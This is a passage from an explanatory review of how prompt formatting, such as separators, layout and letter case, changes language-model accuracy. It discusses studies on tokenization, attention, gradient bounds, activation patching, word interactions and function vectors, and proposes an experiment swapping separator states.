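| Newline and tab instead of a newline | −3.2 | +3.1 |

These losses are much smaller than Su and colleagues' spreads, but they come from a few ordinary separators rather than the worst of 30. With weaker separators, the answers also depended more on the order of the demonstrations (last column), perhaps because the model detected the end of each one less reliably.

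The same study tested ten commercial and open models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4. On these models it varied only the order and position of labels and demonstrations, not the separators. These changes altered between 8.5% and 61.5% of predictions on a five-class sentiment task, so newer models are still sensitive to how a prompt is arranged.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that on a legal yes-or-no task, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time with the standard few-shot prompt and 45.5% with a simpler one. About half of the correct answers were "yes". The answers were valid in form but often wrong, so a more tolerant marking program would not have helped. However, the two prompts differed in more than punctuation.

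Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, presented the same invented facts as plain lines, continuous prose, a table or Markdown, which marks headings and lists with symbols. Up to a nominal length of 64,000 tokens, all five models recalled at least 98% of the facts in every layout. Differences appeared only in longer prompts:

| Model and nominal length | Plain | Markdown | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
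| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 38.3% | 81.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 86.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 tokens | 93.3% | 100% | 96.7% | 95.0% |

Plain lines were the worst layout for one Claude model and the best for another. Each figure comes from only 20 questions asked three times, so the smaller gaps may be noise. About three quarters of Claude Sonnet 5's errors with Markdown were statements that it lacked the information to answer, rather than wrong facts. At that length, the layout seems to have affected both whether the model gave an answer and whether it could find the fact.

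## What changes inside a model when a prompt is reformatted

An accuracy score can show that a separator matters, but not what it changes inside the model. In the film prompt, a newline stands between the reviews. Other separators leave every word in place, but they can change how many tokens the model receives, where those tokens are and which of them mark a boundary:

| Separator | Tokens in the prompt | Position of "loved" | Positions of the boundary tokens |
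|---|---|---|---|
| Newline | 28 | 24 | 10 and 20 |
| "#" | 28 | 24 | 10 and 20 |
| Space | 26 | 22 | None |
| Newline, "#", newline | 32 | 28 | 10–12 and 22–24 |

The tokenizer usually merges a space with the next word, so "Review" after a space is usually a different token from "Review" at the start of a line, and the model starts from a different vector.

Attention is causal, so changing the first separator does not change the states of the nine tokens before it in any layer, unless the tokenizer merges the separator with the label before it. The information that attention has moved from "A joyful film" to "positive" is therefore the same in all four formats. A new separator can affect the answer only through its own state, the states of the tokens after it, and the distances between tokens on either side of it.

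### The number of tokens

A separator might lower accuracy simply by producing more tokens. Chen, Li and colleagues (not the SepLLM team) tested this in *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), using a lookup task similar to Su and colleagues'. The keys and values were random identifiers, and they varied the separators inside these identifiers, such as the hyphen in "550e8400-e29b", rather than between the pairs.

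In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy tended to be lower with separators that produced more tokens (correlation −0.82). Chen and colleagues suggest that a compact prompt helps the model allocate attention within its fixed context window. But the window holds 128,000 tokens, and 40 pairs come to only about 3,000 characters, so the prompt used a small fraction of it. Removing the hyphens should also shorten the prompt, yet Qwen did better with hyphens when the identifiers were short. With longer identifiers, it scored 94.9% without hyphens and 85.4% with them.

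LLaMA-2 is a clearer counterexample. Its tokenizer gives many symbols one token each, so the token count stays the same when one of these separators replaces another, but accuracy still varies. Replacing hyphens with ampersands lowered the chat version's accuracy from 81.0% to 10.2%.

Where the tokenizer cuts the text may matter more than how many pieces it produces. Some tokenizers divide a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Commas in the usual places force the groups 1, 234 and 567 instead. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that such commas made models better at addition. As a control, the study used separators that kept the left-to-right groups but gave the same number of tokens as the commas. It also tried adding spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither reproduced the gain, so the extra tokens were not the cause. This explanation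 suits separators inside numbers and identifiers better than a "#" between two film reviews, which leaves most words in one piece.

### Attention under two formats

Chen and colleagues also looked at how the final token's attention in the last layer spread over a list of 20 pairs:

| Model | Identifiers with hyphens | Identifiers without hyphens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | More even, with more weight in the middle | Peaks at the start and end |
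| LLaMA-2-7B | Peaks at the start and end | More weight in the middle |

Each model did better with the format that gave the middle of the list more attention weight. But there are only four observations, all from one layer, and the researchers didn't alter the attention to test whether accuracy would change. It also isn't obvious that spreading attention evenly would help, since each question depends on only one pair.

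They turned the idea into a score for choosing separators. If μ is the average position of the attention, from 0 at the start of the prompt to 1 at the end, the score is:

```
balance = 1 − 2 |μ − 0.5|
```

The score is highest when the average position is 0.5, the middle. But a model that puts half its attention on the first token and half on the last also averages 0.5, so it gets a perfect score for the pattern the method is supposed to avoid.

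Choosing separators this way raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy by nearly 30% on questions that came with ten documents. On LongBench-v2, a harder set of 503 questions about long texts, accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 1.0 points, or one to five questions. The method may find good separators for some tasks, but that doesn't show that they work because they balance attention.

Familiarity is another possible explanation. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this by rewriting prompts with the most or least frequent tokens in a model's fine-tuning data. They found no clear relation between token frequency and accuracy or attention, but they replaced ordinary tokens rather than separators.

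### A bound on the difference

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, take a more mathematical approach. Suppose two prompts with the same meaning produce the states h₀ and h₁ at some layer, and f(h) is the log-probability of the right answer given the state h. For a small change in the state, f is nearly linear, so its gradient g at h₀ gives the approximate change in the output:

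```
Δh = h₁ − h₀
f(h₁) − f(h₀)  ≈  g · Δh
|g · Δh|  =  ‖g‖ ‖Δh‖ |cos θ|  ≤  ‖g‖ ‖Δh‖
```

Here θ is the angle between g and Δh. A cosine is never larger than 1, so the change can't exceed the length of the gradient times the distance between the states. This bound is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Liu and Chu measured both the distance and the gradient in 11 models with 12 prompt templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to offset this, so the bound rose. They conclude that language models are sensitive to prompts because they push prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas an image classifier draws pictures of the same class together.

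The effect can be small even when the upper bound is large. Suppose the gradient has length 0.1 and the distance is 70. The bound on the change in log-probability is then 7, which would allow the answer's probability to change by a factor of about 1,100. But states in Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072 entries, and two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.018. If the gradient and the shift between states were related only by chance, the log-probability would typically change by about 0.13, or a factor of 1.13 in probability. The bound is mainly useful when it is small enough to rule out a big change.

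The approximation holds only for small changes, so it is also unreliable at a distance of 70. If the gradient were zero at h₀, the formula would give a bound of zero even if the second prompt's output were very different. Liu and Chu acknowledge that a first-order approximation introduces error.

The distance may grow partly because the state vectors get longer, as they usually do when each layer adds to the residual stream. For example, the states (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are 0.63 apart. If both become 100 times as long, they are 63 apart, although the angle between them is the same. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu first scaled every vector to length 1, which limits the distance to 2. They didn't do this for the language models, since a distance of 70 would then be impossible, so the two trends are not comparable.

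### Setting the distance to zero

To test whether the distance causes the sensitivity, Liu and Chu copied the state from one prompt into the run on the other, which makes the distance zero at that layer. They then measured the remaining difference in the right answer's log-probability. These are the results for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-challenge:

| Where they copied the state | Average difference | Share remaining |
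|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 100% |
| A quarter of the way up | 1.66 | 67% |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 43% |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.73 | 29% |

Copying the states of all the tokens would have made the two runs identical from that layer on, and the difference would have been zero, so the copy seems to have covered only the final position. The other tokens still had their original format, and the final position continued to attend to them in the remaining layers, so some of the format's effect reaches it from other tokens in those layers.

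The steady decline is less informative. Copying the final state just before the output would remove the whole difference in any transformer, so later copies should generally remove more. The experiment shows that the final state carries much of the difference between formats, but not that the length of Δh matters. To test whether length matters, one could shorten Δh only in directions that don't affect the answer and check whether the sensitivity stays the same.

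The templates also differ in more than format. Most change the wording, and some end with "Answer:" while others stop after the last option, where a letter is a much less natural continuation. This may be why the template explained more of the variation in the models' output scores than the question did. Only one pair differs purely in its separators, with newlines between the options in one template and spaces in the other, and the published results average over all pairs.

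In a separate comparison that is closer to reformatting, extra or missing spaces, changes of case and added punctuation usually moved the model's internal state further than replacing the same number of words with synonyms, but less far than typing errors. It is unclear whether moving tokens has more effect than replacing them, because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other.

### The same answer from different combinations of words

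A model can also give the same answer in two formats for different reasons. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for such cases by hiding words from the model. Let v(S) be the log-odds of the right answer when the model sees only the words in the set S, with a placeholder for each of the others. The interaction of these words is the part of their joint effect that smaller combinations don't explain:

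```
I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) v(S′)           (all subsets S′ of S)

I({not, good}) = v({not, good}) − v({not}) − v({good}) + v(∅)
               = −1.5 − (−0.2) − 1.0 + 0  =  −2.3
```

In this made-up example, v is the log-odds of "positive". "Good" alone raises it and "not" alone barely changes it, but together they lower it sharply.

One test question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Writing "Answers" and "Answer" in capitals in the template changed the model's choice from the right option to a wrong one. The interaction of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. In another example, the model still chose the correct answer after a change of case, but different combinations of words supported it.

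Qin and colleagues repeated this with 50 open models and five templates that differed only in letter case, whether colons were doubled, and the marks after the option letters. They called an interaction stable if it kept its sign and its size neither more than doubled nor fell by more than half. When the answer changed between two templates, only 2.7% to 6.8% of the important interactions were stable. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

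These shares probably exaggerate the instability. An interaction was counted if it was important under either template, so one that barely passed the threshold in one format and fell well below it in the other counts as unstable. Interactions of many words are also noisier. An interaction of ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so small independent changes of size ε in each add up to about 32ε, compared with 2ε for two words. Qin and colleagues found that interactions of many words were the least stable, but we would expect that from the added noise even if no part of the model were especially fragile.

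Interactions were more stable in larger models, instruction-tuned models, and models given solved examples, with most of the improvement coming from the first example. These tests varied the field names and not the separator between examples, so they don't conflict with the large effects of separators in few-shot prompts. Qin and colleagues also never hid the template itself, so their method can show that a format changes how the answer depends on the question's words, but not whether a separator carries any information.

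### Task signals that depend on the format

A model given a few-shot prompt has to work out which task to do as well as what the examples contain. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models represent the task in different formats. It used seven tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, and presented each as open questions in English, open questions in another language and multiple choice.

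To find the attention heads that carry information about the task, researchers scrambled the example pairs in the prompt, so that "hot → cold" became "house → cold". They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The sum of the average outputs of the heads that raised it most is called a function vector.

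Function vectors for the same task were nearly perpendicular in open and multiple-choice formats, while those for different tasks in the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. When Llama 3.1 70B had to respond to "salty" in another prompt, adding the vector from open English questions about opposites raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. Adding the vector from multiple-choice questions about opposites raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in the multiple-choice prompts began with a bracket. The heads therefore encode the answer's form as well as the task.

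Opiełka and colleagues conclude that these heads have no representation of the task that is independent of format. The similarities alone don't establish this. Suppose a vector has four entries, two for the format and two for the task:

| Function vector | Entries |
|---|---|
| Opposites, open question | (3, 0, 1, 0) |
| Opposites, multiple choice | (0, 3, 1, 0) |
| Synonyms, open question | (3, 0, 0, 1) |

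The first two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, although they represent the task identically. The first and third have a similarity of 0.9. A large format component can therefore produce the published pattern even if a smaller task component is the same in every format. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing them would help determine whether this explains the pattern.

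Patching between formats provides some evidence of a shared component. The table shows the largest effect of any single head in Llama 3.1 70B:

| Head output taken from | Inserted into | Rise in the probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Open English | 0.23 |
| Open English | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| Open French | Open English | 0.41 |
| Open English | Open French | 0.22 |

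Signals from multiple-choice prompts helped with open questions, so later layers could use something in them despite the different format. Signals from open questions hardly helped with multiple-choice ones, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer also requires the right letter. The study didn't compare separators, and a newline and a "#" differ far less than these two formats do. A different separator might change the task signal slightly or not at all.

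### A counting error that commas fix

A small experiment on counting has examined the effect of separators more directly. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five models how often "apple" appears in a list that contains it ten times. With spaces between the words, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. With three other separators it answered correctly:

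| Separator | Answer | Push from layer 26 towards 14 and away from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 14 | +1.75 |
| Comma | 10 | −4.13 |
| Newline | 10 | −2.13 |
| Vertical bar | 10 | −3.13 |

The last column shows how much one late feed-forward block changed the difference between the two answers' scores. Venkatesh argues that the model had the right count but this block overwrote it. Probes could recover the count from the final position in every layer after the embeddings, even when the model answered wrongly. On this account, the new separators kept a later block from overwriting the count, rather than helping information reach the final position.

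The probe may have recovered the length of the prompt instead of a count, because a list with one more "apple" is also one token longer. Disabling the block didn't fix the error. When Venkatesh set its output to zero, the model still answered 14, and when he replaced the output with an average, it answered 11. With the question reworded to ask "how many", the model answered 10 even though the block still pushed towards 14. The block contributes to the error but is not the whole cause.

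The effect also varies between models. Commas did not help Llama-3.2-1B. They helped Qwen2.5-1.5B according to the paper's table, but did not according to its text. Each condition used a single prompt, repeated ten times without random sampling, so the repeats add no information.

The block's output changed because its input at the final position changed, and earlier attention layers must have brought that change there. An explanation based on the late block therefore doesn't require separators to carry the count, but it still depends on attention having passed on something about the format.

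### The rerouting argument

If punctuation stores information and changing punctuation lowers accuracy, it is tempting to explain the second fact by the first. The argument has four steps:

1. Boundary tokens carry information from earlier text to later tokens.
2. A new format replaces, moves or removes these tokens.
3. Information therefore flows through the model differently.
4. Accuracy changes because of this difference in flow.

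Direct evidence supports the first step for some tokens. Copying the states of commas and full stops from one prompt to another changed the answers of several models, and so did patching label words in few-shot prompts. Researchers have studied the separators between demonstrations much less. A newline passes on information about a couplet's rhyme in two Gemma models but has little effect in most others. There seem to be no comparable tests of "#" or "!".

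The second step needs no experiment, since the tokenizer's output shows which tokens have changed. A new separator leaves the label words in place and the first label's state unchanged. One of the main routes information takes through a few-shot prompt therefore remains, although later labels may gather less of it.

The evidence for the third step is indirect. Chen and colleagues found that attention patterns varied with the format, and Su and colleagues found that the output depended more on the correct key when newlines separated the pairs. In Liu and Chu's copying test, tokens elsewhere in the prompt still passed on some effect of the format in later layers. None of these studies traced a piece of information through a separator.

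The fourth step has no direct evidence, and there are other possible explanations. A format can change the form of the answer, how the tokenizer splits a number, or the behaviour of a late block. The argument also fits lookup tasks, where the model can't answer without information from the list, better than MMLU prompts, where the demonstrations are solved questions about other facts and the model hardly needs their content. A separator that lowers MMLU accuracy by 20 points is more likely to have disrupted the model's prediction of what to write next than to have lost a stored summary.

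### Swapping separators between formats

The lookup task is therefore a good place to test the argument. The experiment would need a separator that works well, such as a newline, and another single-token separator that works badly:

1. Run the list with newlines and save the state at each newline, from a middle layer upwards.
2. Run the same list with the bad separator and overwrite its states in those layers with the saved ones.
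3. Check whether the model now returns the right value.

As with the exchanged labels in Gao and Gao's experiment, the two prompts differ only at the patched tokens, so patching those tokens at every layer would only reproduce the good format's output. If patching starts at a higher layer, the other tokens keep the states they formed in the bad format up to that point. Varying the starting layer would show at which layers the separators matter.

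A recovery could come from stored pairs or only from clearer boundaries, and a second source prompt can distinguish between the two. Suppose the list contains "river: 2", and the saved states come from a list with newlines in which the same line is "river: 5":

| What the newlines contribute after the starting layer | States from the same list | States from the list with "river: 5" |
|---|---|---|
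| The stored pair | More answers of 2 | More answers of 5 |
| A clearer boundary | More answers of 2 | More answers of 2 |
| Nothing | No change | No change |

The reverse swap, from the bad format into the good one, would test whether the newlines' states are necessary. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes two safeguards for such experiments. One is to patch a prompt with its own states, which should change nothing. The other is to check that the answer itself changes, since a small shift in probabilities shows only that the patch affected the model. Patching an equal number of other tokens, such as the colons, would show whether separators are special.

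Patching is harder when the two formats have different numbers of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models respond to damaged prompts, leaves such pairs out of its patching tests because their positions no longer correspond. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) lines up the section headings in two prompts and matches the tokens between headings by relative position. If one section has 10 tokens and the other has 20, the fifth token corresponds roughly to the tenth. Neither approach fully handles the comparison between a newline and a space, because the prompt with spaces has no separator token to overwrite.

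No published study appears to have run the full experiment. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) came close in one respect, by copying the state of a quotation mark between translation prompts, including prompts with "@" in place of the quotation marks. When the prompts shared a template, replacing this state in layers 0 to 11 with one from an unrelated translation did no harm, so the mark held nothing specific to the task in those layers. But the mark was the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so the test does not show what an earlier separator stores.

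*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) patched more of the prompt. The study placed trained vectors in front of logic problems, which changed a model's answers without changing any words. It then restored the original states at different tokens and measured how much of the change disappeared:

| Tokens restored in layer 35 of 40 | Share of the change removed |
|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 80% |
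| The token where the model answers | 5% |
| The words of the logic problem | 0% |

These figures come from 36 cases in a Qwen3.6 model. Neither the problem's words alone nor the answer position alone accounted for most of the effect. It may have been in the instructions and formatting, or spread over several groups of tokens so that restoring one group was not enough. The study changed the prompt with trained vectors rather than a new separator, but repeating the comparison with separators as their own group would be a large part of the missing experiment.
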